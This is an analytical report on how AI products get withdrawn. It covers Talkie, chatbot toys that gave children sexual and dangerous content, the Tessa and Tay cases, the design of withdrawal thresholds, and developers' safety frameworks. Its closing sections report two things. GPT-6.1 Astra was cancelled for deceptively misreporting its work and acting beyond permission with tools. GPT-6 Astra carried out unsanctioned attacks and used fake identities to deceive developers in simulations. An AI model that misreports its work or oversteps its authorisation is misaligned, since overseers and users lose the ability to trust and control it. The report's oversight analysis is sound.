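Apple was much slower when measured from the first public complaints. By June 2026, a *Herald Sun* report reproduced by the Australian Psychological Society had described role-play on Talkie about self-harm and a teacher's sexual abuse of a student. A Brisbane mother had also named the app in ChannelNews' *Brisbane Mother Demands AI Crackdown After 12-Year-Old Daughter Exposed To ‘Self-Harm’ Chatbots*. Apple left Talkie up for at least five months after the press first described the problem. It may not have seen those articles, but it was unlikely to miss a request for comment from two news organizations.

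### The rule Apple cited

Apple gave sexual content as its reason. *Chatbot IA sur l'App Store* (Fernandez, 2026) notes that Apple did not say whether the material it examined had been shown to minors. The reports do not mention a numbered guideline either, although Apple has cited them in other cases. *Apple Pulls Tea and TeaOnHer From App Store* (Particle.news) reports that when Apple removed the two date-reviewing apps in October 2025, it named guidelines 1.2, 5.1.2 and 5.6 and said the developers had failed to make the changes it asked for.

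A rule against sexual content covers only part of what parents complained about. The Brisbane mother said Talkie "grooms and degrades a child without producing explicit content", and Max's insults to the 12-year-old were not sexual. MiniMax could meet Apple's stated objection by removing every explicit conversation and still offer a character that alternately humiliates and comforts a child.

Apple could also have noticed, without reading any chats, that Talkie's minimum age didn't match its App Store rating. The app was rated 18+, but Reuters found that it turned away only children under 14 or under 16, depending on the country, and took users' word for their age. A 16-year-old could therefore give their real age and still sign up. According to Faisal, an Australian survey found that around 50,000 children aged 10 to 17 had used Talkie.

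MiniMax did not respond to questions from ABC or Reuters, and Subsup had earlier not responded to the *Herald Sun*. Talkie's rules already banned harassing or humiliating minors and producing explicit sexual content, as 凤凰网 notes, so MiniMax had broken its own promises as well as Apple's rules.

### What the removal left in place

After Apple removed Talkie from the App Store, the app kept working on iPhones that already had it, and anyone could still use its website. It also stayed on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Reuters reported that it was rated 18+ there, but Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, found the US listing still marked "Teen" on November 28. Google has not explained why it kept the app.

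Talkie is not known to have returned to the App Store, though it did return after an earlier absence. Fernandez cites a stock exchange filing in which MiniMax said that an earlier version was missing from the store in some countries from December 2024 to February 2025. Average daily downloads fell by about 16,800, a loss of more than a million over ten weeks. Chen, in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*, reported that the cause was unspecified "technical reasons", while Faisal writes that Apple had objected to user-made material. If Faisal is right, Apple had known for almost two years that Talkie needed monitoring.

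### Kumma, the talking bear

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tests toys every year before Christmas and first included AI toys in 2025. Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, did worst. It told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and it discussed sexual fetishes with them. Buckley reports in *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids* that toys' safeguards could begin to break down after about ten minutes of conversation. A child may well talk to a toy for longer than that. Bing Chat had also become less reliable in long sessions.

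FoloToy suspended sales within days of the report and announced a safety review. OpenAI separately cut off the company's access for violating its policies. The Kumma bear was back on sale before the end of November. FoloToy said it had spent a week testing the bear and strengthening its safeguards, but no outside body had to approve its return.

OpenAI had a written rule that covered Kumma. Briefly's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* quotes an OpenAI statement saying that the company's policies forbid using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old" and bind every developer who uses its API. OpenAI also runs programs that look for violations, but they evidently did not lead it to stop Kumma before PIRG published its results. One likely difficulty is that the supplier receives only text, so a question about matches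 looks much the same whether it comes from a camper or a four-year-old, unless the toymaker says who is asking.

Cutting off one developer also did nothing about other toys. PIRG published more tests a month later, and *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) describes a growing market in which toymakers were misusing AI companies' models.

### The tests before Amazon's decision

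By late October 2026, nearly 30 AI toys were on sale on Amazon's British site, and campaigners later counted about 50 on its American one. On November 6, Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reported that at least 28 chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. PIRG published its second round of results on November 17, after testing seven toys. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled*, describes the failures of two of them, and a campaign group, a broadcaster and a parent tested others:

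| Tester | Toy | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| PIRG | GoLabs AI panda | Gave sexually explicit information, explained how to light a match and listed ten places to look for knives |
| PIRG | Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Gave explicit information and pointed to dangerous household objects, after also failing in 2025 |
| Alliance 4 Children | A plush bunny for ages three and up | Suggested that a child could consent to being touched for pleasure |
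| NBC News | Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat | Described gang rape and executions from history in graphic detail |
| Ben Gillenwater, a cybersecurity expert and father | Curio's Grem | Offered to be his friend when he said he had no adults to talk to |

These results show that toys on sale could fail badly, but not how often they fail in ordinary play. Testers steer conversations toward dangerous subjects more persistently than most children would. Grem's result is less clear-cut than the panda's. When Gillenwater raised sex and drugs, Grem told him to talk to an adult, and it gave the same advice when he first said he was lonely.

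### From single listings to a whole category

Amazon at first removed toys one at a time. It took down the plush bunny that Alliance 4 Children had tested, but another seller was offering it 48 hours later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). Amazon then removed the second listing. Taking down one listing does not keep a toy off a site where many sellers can offer the same goods.

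On November 23, more than 150 groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, asking them to stop selling all AI toys until they were "shown to be safe", rather than have them withdrawn "one at a time". On December 2, the children's advocacy group Fairplay announced that Amazon was well on its way to removing most chatbot toys. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that dozens of toys identified by PIRG and NBC were gone. *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the toys were removed from the US site.

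Amazon unlisted most AI chatbot toys 15 days after PIRG's new report, but more than a year after PIRG first warned about such toys. New laws may have influenced the decision. New York had just enacted a five-year ban on chatbot toys, and KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that California will soon stop their sale for four years.

Under Amazon's new condition, brands selling AI toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements" (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Amazon did not publicly explain how a toy could qualify. Rachel Franz of Fairplay complained that the process was unclear and said a few toys had "slipped through the cracks". AI companions for adults stayed on sale.

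eBay went further. Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*, announced its decision for Fairplay on December 4, and Brinsa describes it as a worldwide ban on children's toys that connect to companion chatbots. A ban is easier to enforce than an approval system because eBay only has to recognize a chatbot toy, without judging what it says. But it also excludes any toy that would pass a good test, and gives makers no reason to build one for eBay's customers. Amazon's approach leaves room for safer toys if its requirements are strict enough, which outsiders cannot yet judge.

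### Delisting and recall

When a shop delists a toy, it protects only people who have not bought it yet. In a safety recall, the maker or seller, often working with a public authority, warns owners about the danger, tells them to stop using the product and usually offers a repair, a replacement or a refund. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees toy recalls.

Amazon's decision to stop selling the GoLabs panda did not affect the toys it had already sold. Parents who bought one on November 10, three weeks before the decision, may not know that it failed PIRG's tests unless they followed the news. Brinsa notes that neither Amazon nor eBay has said what will happen to the toys they already sold. The campaigners' letter had asked both companies to offer refunds. Amazon keeps records of its customers' orders, so it could at least write to the buyers.

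A chatbot toy is in one way easier to recall than a crib or a car seat, because the maker can change the system prompt, switch to a safer model or turn off the chat without getting the toy back. But someone has to make the company act, and parents can't tell whether a toy fixed remotely is now safe. Turning off the chat also takes away what they paid for, so a fair recall would still include a refund. Recall procedures developed around physical dangers such as choking and fire, and it is less clear how they apply to a toy whose danger comes from what it says.

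### Who checks the rules

OpenAI and Apple both had rules before these failures, and OpenAI's were fairly specific about sexual content and children. Neither company is known to have acted on Kumma or on the November 2026 version of Talkie until outsiders brought it evidence. Amazon's case is harder to judge because its statement does not give a start date for the approval requirement. Amazon either had the requirement before November and failed to enforce it on dozens of toys, or introduced it after the failure.

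Apple and Amazon can't listen to every conversation, and they would invade children's privacy if they tried. But PIRG found serious faults by buying seven toys and talking to them. Amazon could do the same with every kind of AI toy it sells, at very little cost. Each test would have to last longer than ten minutes, and Amazon would need to repeat it whenever the maker changed the AI model, which could happen within months of a toy passing.

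## What studies of many withdrawals have found

Two groups of researchers have looked for patterns across dozens of cases. In 2024 Johnson and colleagues compared 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which ended with the algorithm being abandoned. In 2026 Chappidi and Singh searched 2,109 database entries and counted 91 abandoned AI systems. Both studies extend beyond consumer products, and much of the material concerns software that governments use to predict crime, allocate benefits or detect fraud, often without the knowledge of the people affected.

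### Forty campaigns

Johnson and colleagues started with cases they knew from research articles. In the second half of 2023 they read every entry in three databases of AI incidents, and they asked academics and an advocacy group for further examples. Most of the cases they found came from the United States and Europe, so they also searched elsewhere. They chose 40 cases that covered many fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct events. They stopped adding cases when further ones revealed nothing new.

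For each case they built a timeline and recorded who ran the system, whom it could harm, who objected and whether the owner had explained its decision. Comparing the timelines gave them six phases:

1. **Discovery:** The public learns that a system exists or that it does harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** Critics collect evidence, for example by testing the system or requesting official records.
3. **Dissemination:** They spread their findings through protests, social media or the press.
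4. **Dialogue:** The owner answers its critics, or faces them in court.
5. **Decision:** The owner or an authority keeps, repairs or abandons the system.
6. **Death:** The owner moves on to something else, and people whom the system harmed seek redress.

The phases can overlap, repeat or be missing. Only four of the 40 systems in the researchers' *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* are chatbots: Tay, Galactica, Lee Luda and Tessa. They coded Galactica as "complicated", presumably because Meta closed the demo but left the model available to researchers.

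### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, put it on its website in February 2022. According to *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, it led at-risk women aged 18 to 30 through eight conversations on subjects such as media images and exercise. The original Tessa could only choose among replies that people had written in advance, and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built it, said that by design it "couldn't go off the rails".

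In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that let the chatbot write new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass considered the change part of its contract, while NEDA said nobody had told it about the change.

Johnson and colleagues date the discovery phase to May 24, 2023, when NPR reported that NEDA was closing its human helpline and promoting Tessa instead. NEDA had decided to do this after the helpline's staff unionized. The report led Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, to try the chatbot. Her test was the diagnosis phase. She asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

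In the dissemination phase, Maxwell described the conversation in an Instagram post that went viral. The dialogue began when a NEDA vice president accused her of lying and asked for proof. Maxwell sent screenshots, and the vice president deleted the comment and retracted it. NEDA made its decision on May 30, less than 24 hours after it received the screenshots. It said it had taken Tessa down "until further notice for a complete investigation" (Fortune, 2023).

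After the death phase, NEDA had neither the chatbot nor the helpline, which tens of thousands of people had contacted each year. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the two decisions had been separate and pointed to a screening tool and other resources. According to *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025), NEDA said Tessa would stay offline until it had adequate safeguards. NEDA is not known to have had a rule that required the withdrawal.

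Events at Tessa were less orderly than the six phases suggest. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder group, showed NEDA that Tessa was telling users to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. That wording soon disappeared, and Tessa stayed online. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that in early 2023 NEDA itself reported an answer written by the new feature. If he is right, NEDA had a sign months before Maxwell's test that Tessa was no longer limited to its script. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

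Johnson and colleagues record more than a year between Tessa's release and the discovery of its failure, then less than a month until its abandonment. If discovery is dated to Ostroff's private complaint instead, the intervals are about eight months and seven months.

### Publicity and denial

Owners usually reacted sooner when criticism spread widely. Oregon's child welfare agency had used a screening algorithm for about four years when the Associated Press published a critical story about such tools. Two weeks later, the agency decided to stop using its algorithm. Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin, but the company did not respond until one complaint went viral. It then invited the user who had complained to a private call and kept the feature.

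Ostroff's private complaint about Tessa led to an edit, while Maxwell's public one led to a shutdown. Maxwell's complaint was also more serious, because advice to cut calories is more dangerous to someone with an eating disorder than the advice to eat fruit that Ostroff reported. Johnson and colleagues write that highly visible cases were "significantly more likely" to get a timely response. This is plausible, but they picked the cases by hand and compared timelines, so they did not measure the effect of visibility.

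They also found that many owners first denied the harm and later backed down under public pressure, as NEDA did. They reasonably argue that owners who accept criticism at once can act faster, but two of their own cases are evidence against this. When users suspected in 2020 that Twitter's photo-cropping tool was racially biased, Twitter immediately promised to work on the problem but did not give up the tool until 2021. NEDA called its critic a liar but shut Tessa down within about a day. An owner's first reply may matter less than how easily the owner can manage without the product.

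### Choice and compulsion

The case database clearly marks 23 systems as abandoned. Owners' decisions played at least some part in ending 15 of them, and courts, authorities or new laws alone ended the other eight.

Johnson and colleagues write that abandoning a system through executive or judicial enforcement always took significantly longer, often several years. It was also expensive. In Idaho, where an algorithm had cut disabled people's home care budgets, the lawyers who challenged it spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts.

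The database supports this as a tendency, with exceptions. Among systems with a recorded time, five of the seven that officials alone ended lasted more than a year after criticism began, compared with one of the eight that owners alone ended. But in less than a month, a New Zealand minister halted a plan to predict child abuse, and a São Paulo judge suspended facial recognition in the city's metro. Italy's order against ChatGPT, which is not among the 40 cases, came ten days after the data leak.

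The difference does not prove that courts and regulators cause the delay. People usually sue only after an owner has refused to give in, so courts receive the cases in which owners resist most. Some systems are also harder to withdraw than others. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than software on which other work depended. NEDA only had to take a chatbot off its website, whereas Arkansas, after losing a court case over its home care algorithm, had to find another way to assess everyone who needed care.

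### Ninety-one abandoned systems

Chappidi and Singh studied why organizations abandon AI systems. In October 2025 they searched the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, checking the field that describes the organization's response for 13 words such as "suspension", "pause" and "removal". They found 143 entries and discarded 52, either because no AI system was involved or because the system had not really been abandoned. Of the remaining 91 systems, 77 had already been in use.

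They also surveyed people who work on AI. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, only one of which had been deployed. A system in either group could have been abandoned for several reasons.

| Cause | 91 database cases | 12 surveyed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, experts or others affected | 48 | 5 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 2 |
| Development problems | 26 | 12 |
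| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 6 |
| Problems within the organization | 3 | 7 |

The paper's numbers are slightly inconsistent. A summary table gives 45, 37 and 23 for feedback, legal concerns and development problems in the database cases, and another table lists development problems in only 11 of the surveyed projects. These discrepancies are far smaller than the contrast between the columns.

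The most common ethical concerns in the database were discrimination and privacy, which each appeared in 41 cases. The surveyed projects failed for more ordinary reasons. One team wanted to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labor abuses, but lacked reliable data on which vessels were offenders. Another gave up building its own language model because it had too little data and computing power, and using an existing model was easier.

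The reasons for withdrawing public products come from reporters, who can see screenshots and lawsuits but seldom a budget, while the reasons for dropping internal projects come from employees, who know the budget. The two groups of systems also differ in how far development had got. The findings therefore do not establish that companies withdraw public products for ethical reasons and drop internal projects for practical ones. For example, critics worried that Stanford University's language model Alpaca would spread misinformation, but when Stanford abandoned it, the spokesperson publicly cited only the cost of maintaining it. An ethical complaint in the press may be the cause of a withdrawal, one of several causes, or something the owner would have ignored if the product had been profitable.

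Withdrawals of government systems are better documented. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 systems that officials had paused, canceled or banned, and draws on interviews with 23 people about 12 of them. The most common factor was officials' doubts about whether the system worked (31 cases), ahead of criticism or protest from civil society (26), critical media investigations (24) and legal action (19). Press coverage contributed to 17 of the 31 cancellations of systems already in use. These results suggest that internal doubts and outside pressure often work together, and that a study based mainly on news reports will understate the doubts.

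### Why the counts give no odds

In Johnson and colleagues' study, 24 of 40 campaigns (60 percent) succeeded. In Chappidi and Singh's, abandoned systems make up about 4 percent of the entries. Neither figure shows how likely a company is to withdraw a failing product. Researchers chose the 40 campaigns for variety and good documentation, and Chappidi and Singh's entries include scams and other incidents in which there was no product for an owner to withdraw.

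The databases also contain a skewed sample of failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a failure and a database entry. Somebody must detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. As a hypothetical example, a scandal with an 80 percent chance of passing each filter would have about a 26 percent chance of reaching the database, while a quieter failure with a 50 percent chance at each filter would have less than a 2 percent chance. The framework's example of an incident likely to get through is a US chatbot producing shocking output that goes viral and draws a company statement, as happened in many of the best-known withdrawals.

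According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, AI incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies because the databases rely on media reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. If a company quietly removes a chatbot because of such a harm, the withdrawal may not appear in any database.

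*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found tagged responses for only 48 of the 962 incidents in another collection, the AI Incident Database. The database's editors began tagging responses in 2023, and just 5.8 percent of the incidents added since then have a tagged response. A missing tag can mean that the company did nothing or that nobody recorded what it did.

Chappidi and Singh also left out systems that came back, including some that returned after a change. This suits a study of abandonment but excludes many of the best-known pauses. Under their rule, ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy and Google's six-month pause on Gemini's pictures of people would not count. Johnson and colleagues were less strict and counted Lee Luda as abandoned, although it had returned in 2022.

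To estimate the odds that a failing product is withdrawn, researchers would need to list failing products before anyone knew which would be withdrawn, and then follow them all. Nobody has such a list. The true rate could be higher or lower than the rate in the databases, which miss both quiet withdrawals and failing products that stay on sale.

### What remains after a shutdown

In *AI Debris*, Victor Frimpong argues that organizations wrongly treat switching off a system as the end of the matter. He sorts what remains into six kinds:

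- lost public trust
- responsibility that nobody accepts
- human skills that staff have lost
- records that contain the system's errors
- working routines built around the system
- harm to particular people that nobody has put right

The evidence is strongest for the last of these. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned a system after using it did not reconsider its past decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not review rejected résumés, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. But after protests in 2020, British exam boards replaced algorithm-assigned grades with teachers' assessments, and the Idaho settlement restored people's original care budgets.

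Compensation was even rarer. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut using an algorithm, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. No owner in the study paid for psychological or other nonfinancial harm.

Frimpong's best-documented example is a system that the Dutch tax authority used until 2019 to look for fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many fell into debt, and youth services took more than 1,600 children from their homes. The harm continued for years after the authority stopped using the system. Johnson and colleagues write that the government paid €30,000 to every family it had falsely accused, but Frimpong cites government reports from 2021 showing that fewer than half of the recognized victims had received payments. Both can be right only if the rest were paid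 later.

There is much less evidence for lasting changes in how staff work. Frimpong's example is Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which gave applicants one to five stars and learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". He suggests that its categories could have influenced recruiters after Amazon dropped it, but admits that this is an inference with no published evidence. Sources disagree on whether Amazon used the tool. Johnson and colleagues' database lists it as never deployed, while Frimpong cites reports that recruiters looked at its recommendations.

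Withdrawing a chatbot usually leaves fewer past decisions to review, because most chatbots do not decide who gets a job or a benefit. Tay, for example, left none. But an organization may have dismissed the people who did the work before, as NEDA did, and switching off the chatbot does not reinstate them.

A withdrawn system can also turn up somewhere else. Johnson and colleagues call this reincarnation, and it is not one of Frimpong's six kinds. São Paulo's metro introduced a new facial recognition system within a year of the judge's order, saying this one complied with the law. Palo Alto and other cities dropped PredPol's software, which predicted where crimes would happen, but the company still had contracts with dozens more. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with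 "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 another police supplier, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's technology and kept versions of the software going.

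## Rules for withdrawal written before the failure

Almost no company that withdrew an AI product after a public failure has cited a rule that required it to. The US standards agency NIST, five leading AI developers and the EU have published documents about stopping AI systems. But the developers' documents mostly concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and would not have applied to Tay, Galactica or Gemini's pictures of people.

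### What a usable rule contains

A good withdrawal criterion lets the person on duty act at three in the morning without calling a meeting. For that it needs six parts. Halden, the invented maker of the chatbot Pip, had a rule with the first five:

| Part | Halden's rule |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Degrading pictures of real people that a reviewer has confirmed |
| Threshold | Ten |
| Time window | One day |
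| Named decider | The engineer on duty |
| Action | Turn off the picture feature |
| Condition for return | Missing |

Real companies tend to leave out the last part as well, or state it as loosely as Microsoft did for Tay's return. Italy's terms for ChatGPT are a rare example of conditions that outsiders could check.

A condition for restoring a model's output can use numbers too. If testers try 3,000 prompts designed to produce degrading pictures and get none, Halden can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such prompts would produce one. That would be a reasonable condition for turning picture generation back on, although the test doesn't cover kinds of prompts the testers didn't think of.

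### Three rules for Tay

The effect of a withdrawal rule depends heavily on which quantity it measures and where it sets the threshold. Suppose Tay's 96,000 tweets were spread evenly over its 16 hours online, at 100 a minute, and 1 in 1,000 was severe, such as praise for Hitler. Tay would then have posted 96 severe tweets, or one every ten minutes on average. These figures are only an illustration, because the real abuse came in bursts.

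| Rule: switch off Tay after | When the rule applies, on average | Severe tweets by then |
|---|---|---|
| The first severe tweet | 10 minutes | 1 |
| Ten severe tweets | 100 minutes | 10 |
| More than 1 percent of tweets are severe | Never | 96 |

The first rule is very quick but depends heavily on luck, with a one in ten chance of ending the experiment within the first minute. The second is steadier, and nine times out of ten it would take effect between about 54 and 157 minutes after launch. The third is less strict than it sounds, because it allows ten times as many severe tweets as Tay would have posted in this example.

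"Never" is correct only if Microsoft measures the percentage over a long enough period. In an hour, Tay would post 6,000 tweets, and more than 60 would have to be severe to trigger the rule, when only six are expected. Measured over a single minute, two severe tweets out of 100 would be enough. That would happen by chance about four times during the day, the first time after roughly three and a half hours. A rule that sets a percentage therefore also needs to set a time window.

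Someone also has to notice the severe tweets. Users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 flagged fewer than one in ten of its inappropriate messages. If Tay's users had flagged tweets at a similar rate, a rule based on ten flagged tweets would have taken about 17 hours to apply. Microsoft had already switched Tay off by then without such a rule.

### A billion answers a day

A rule that withdraws a product after its first severe output would have suited Tay, but it would not work for a large service. A chatbot that gives a billion answers a day, one in a million of them severe, would produce 1,000 severe answers a day, or one about every 86 seconds. Yet each of its answers would be a thousand times less likely to be severe than one of Tay's tweets. The company would have to switch the chatbot off within a minute or two of every restart. Waiting for ten severe answers would only extend this to about a quarter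 of an hour.

Large services need rules based on rates or on departures from the normal number. If a service normally gives 1,000 severe answers a day, chance alone moves the daily total by only about 30 up or down, so a total of 1,300 almost certainly means that something has changed. But if a faulty update increased severe answers by half, the count would take about 21 hours to reach 1,300. A company can also use an hourly rule, which is faster but less sensitive. With a threshold of 80 severe answers an hour, about twice the normal number, it would catch a tripling in around 40 minutes but miss the smaller increase.

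Rates this low are also hard to measure. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen answers will almost certainly find no severe ones, and they would need to read about 100 million to find 100. The company therefore has to rely on software to pick out suspicious answers for people to check, and its count will leave out any severe answers the software misses.

A rate rule also means the company accepts some number of severe answers as normal. That may be unavoidable for insults, but it is indefensible for sexual images of children. For those, a low absolute count should be enough to pause the feature at any scale. When Grok was producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualized images an hour, a limit of 100 confirmed images would have stopped the tool within minutes if xAI had been counting them.

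### NIST's voluntary guide

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, is a guide for any organization that builds or uses AI. It recommends that organizations have a way to deactivate systems that show "performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use", and that they assign responsibility for doing so. It also recommends a procedure for safely decommissioning systems, which means taking them out of service permanently. Where severe harm is imminent or already happening, it recommends stopping until the organization can manage the risk.

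In a 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST advised organizations to set specific criteria for deactivating a system and to review them regularly. The supplement covers hateful content, privacy and "confabulation", NIST's word for confident falsehoods, so the failures of Tay, Lee Luda and Galactica would all fall within it. NIST also advised organizations to consider users' emotional entanglement with a system before decommissioning it, which could have helped OpenAI when it removed GPT-4o a year later.

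NIST reasonably lets each organization set the thresholds and choose who decides, since a hospital and a game studio should not tolerate the same errors. But a company can then follow the advice with a criterion so lenient that it never applies, and nobody can penalize it because the guide is voluntary. The "intended use" test also has a gap, because a feature can fail publicly while doing what its makers intended, as Google Earth's image button and the @-mentions in Meta's Muse Image did.

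### What the developers' safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. California has required the largest developers to publish and follow one since January 2026. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

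| Developer and text | Main risks | Consequence of reaching a threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Stronger safeguards before release, and at the highest level during development too | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research | Planned safeguards and published risk reports | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
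| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control | Safety review before launch | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | No release at the "high" level, no further development at "critical" | Senior staff |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control | Safeguards, and possibly a temporary shutdown | The company |

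Meta has since published a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which adds loss of control to its list.

None of the five frameworks would have required a company to withdraw a chatbot for racist, false or privacy-violating answers. Tay's praise of Hitler would not have reached any of their thresholds, however long it continued. xAI's framework comes closest, because it limits dishonesty on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true when pressured to lie. Under xAI's limit, a model passed if it lied in fewer than half of the test's cases.

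The five companies' focus on catastrophe was partly a choice, and OpenAI narrowed its own list of risks in April 2025 when it stopped tracking persuasion. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was "a mistake given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Another critic warned that persuasion could be very dangerous to individuals such as children. Just over a week after the change, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts.

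Most of the five texts also deal mainly with what happens before release. Anthropic's 2025 policy did include a specific withdrawal rule. If a model in use turned out to need stronger safeguards and Anthropic could provide neither those nor an adequate substitute, it would "de-deploy" the model, replace it with a less capable one, and bring it back once the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the policy relies much less on fixed commitments of this kind, so the rule is no longer a firm guide to what Anthropic would do. xAI made a weaker commitment, saying only that it might temporarily shut down a system that made a catastrophe more likely.

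### Astra reaches a threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI told reporters it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra had reached the company's threshold for "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a critical model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

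OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. The Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy, requires better safeguards for a model that reaches the highest threshold but still allows OpenAI to release it.

This rule is useful because OpenAI acted on it before it was sure of the danger. A company that has to prove a danger first will usually act late, while "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Few of the earlier cases worked that way. In 2024, for instance, Google acted only after Gemini's pictures had spread across social media.

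### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed on something outside the Preparedness Framework's main risks. It was due in October 2026 and would have powered ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On September 28, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The public had never had access to the model, so this was a cancellation rather than a withdrawal.

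*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the *Journal*'s account that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also "would push ahead on a task without asking the user for permission", sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. In a hypothetical case, a user asks the model to tidy a folder, and it deletes files without asking, then reports that it only moved them. Each fault makes the other more dangerous, because a user who receives a false report has no reason to look for the missing files.

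Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it reported its work (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). It had improved on "laziness", or giving up too easily. Jain described a trade-off in which training a model to keep going may make it carry on when it should stop, but a model that stops to ask at every obstacle is tiresome to use.

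OpenAI applied the bar itself, and no outside body is known to have taken part. Jain explained the decision but did not say who had made it. Only part of the bar was public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the previous model, covers obeying restrictions and avoiding deceptive interactions with users, and includes tests of deception in coding and with a broken search tool. OpenAI had also described "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for that model. After the GPT-4o episode in 2025, it had promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. An outsider could therefore have known in September what OpenAI tested and that a bad result might stop a release. But Jain gave no score that GPT-6.1 Astra had to reach, and OpenAI is not known to have published one.

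The word "bar" suggests a fixed level, while "regressed" suggests a comparison with the previous model. The difference matters because the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, also behaved badly. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive developers. The institute said the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but its researcher Robert Kirk still found the behavior concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real (Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale. A company that only compares each new model with the last one can leave a bad model in use even when it blocks a worse one.

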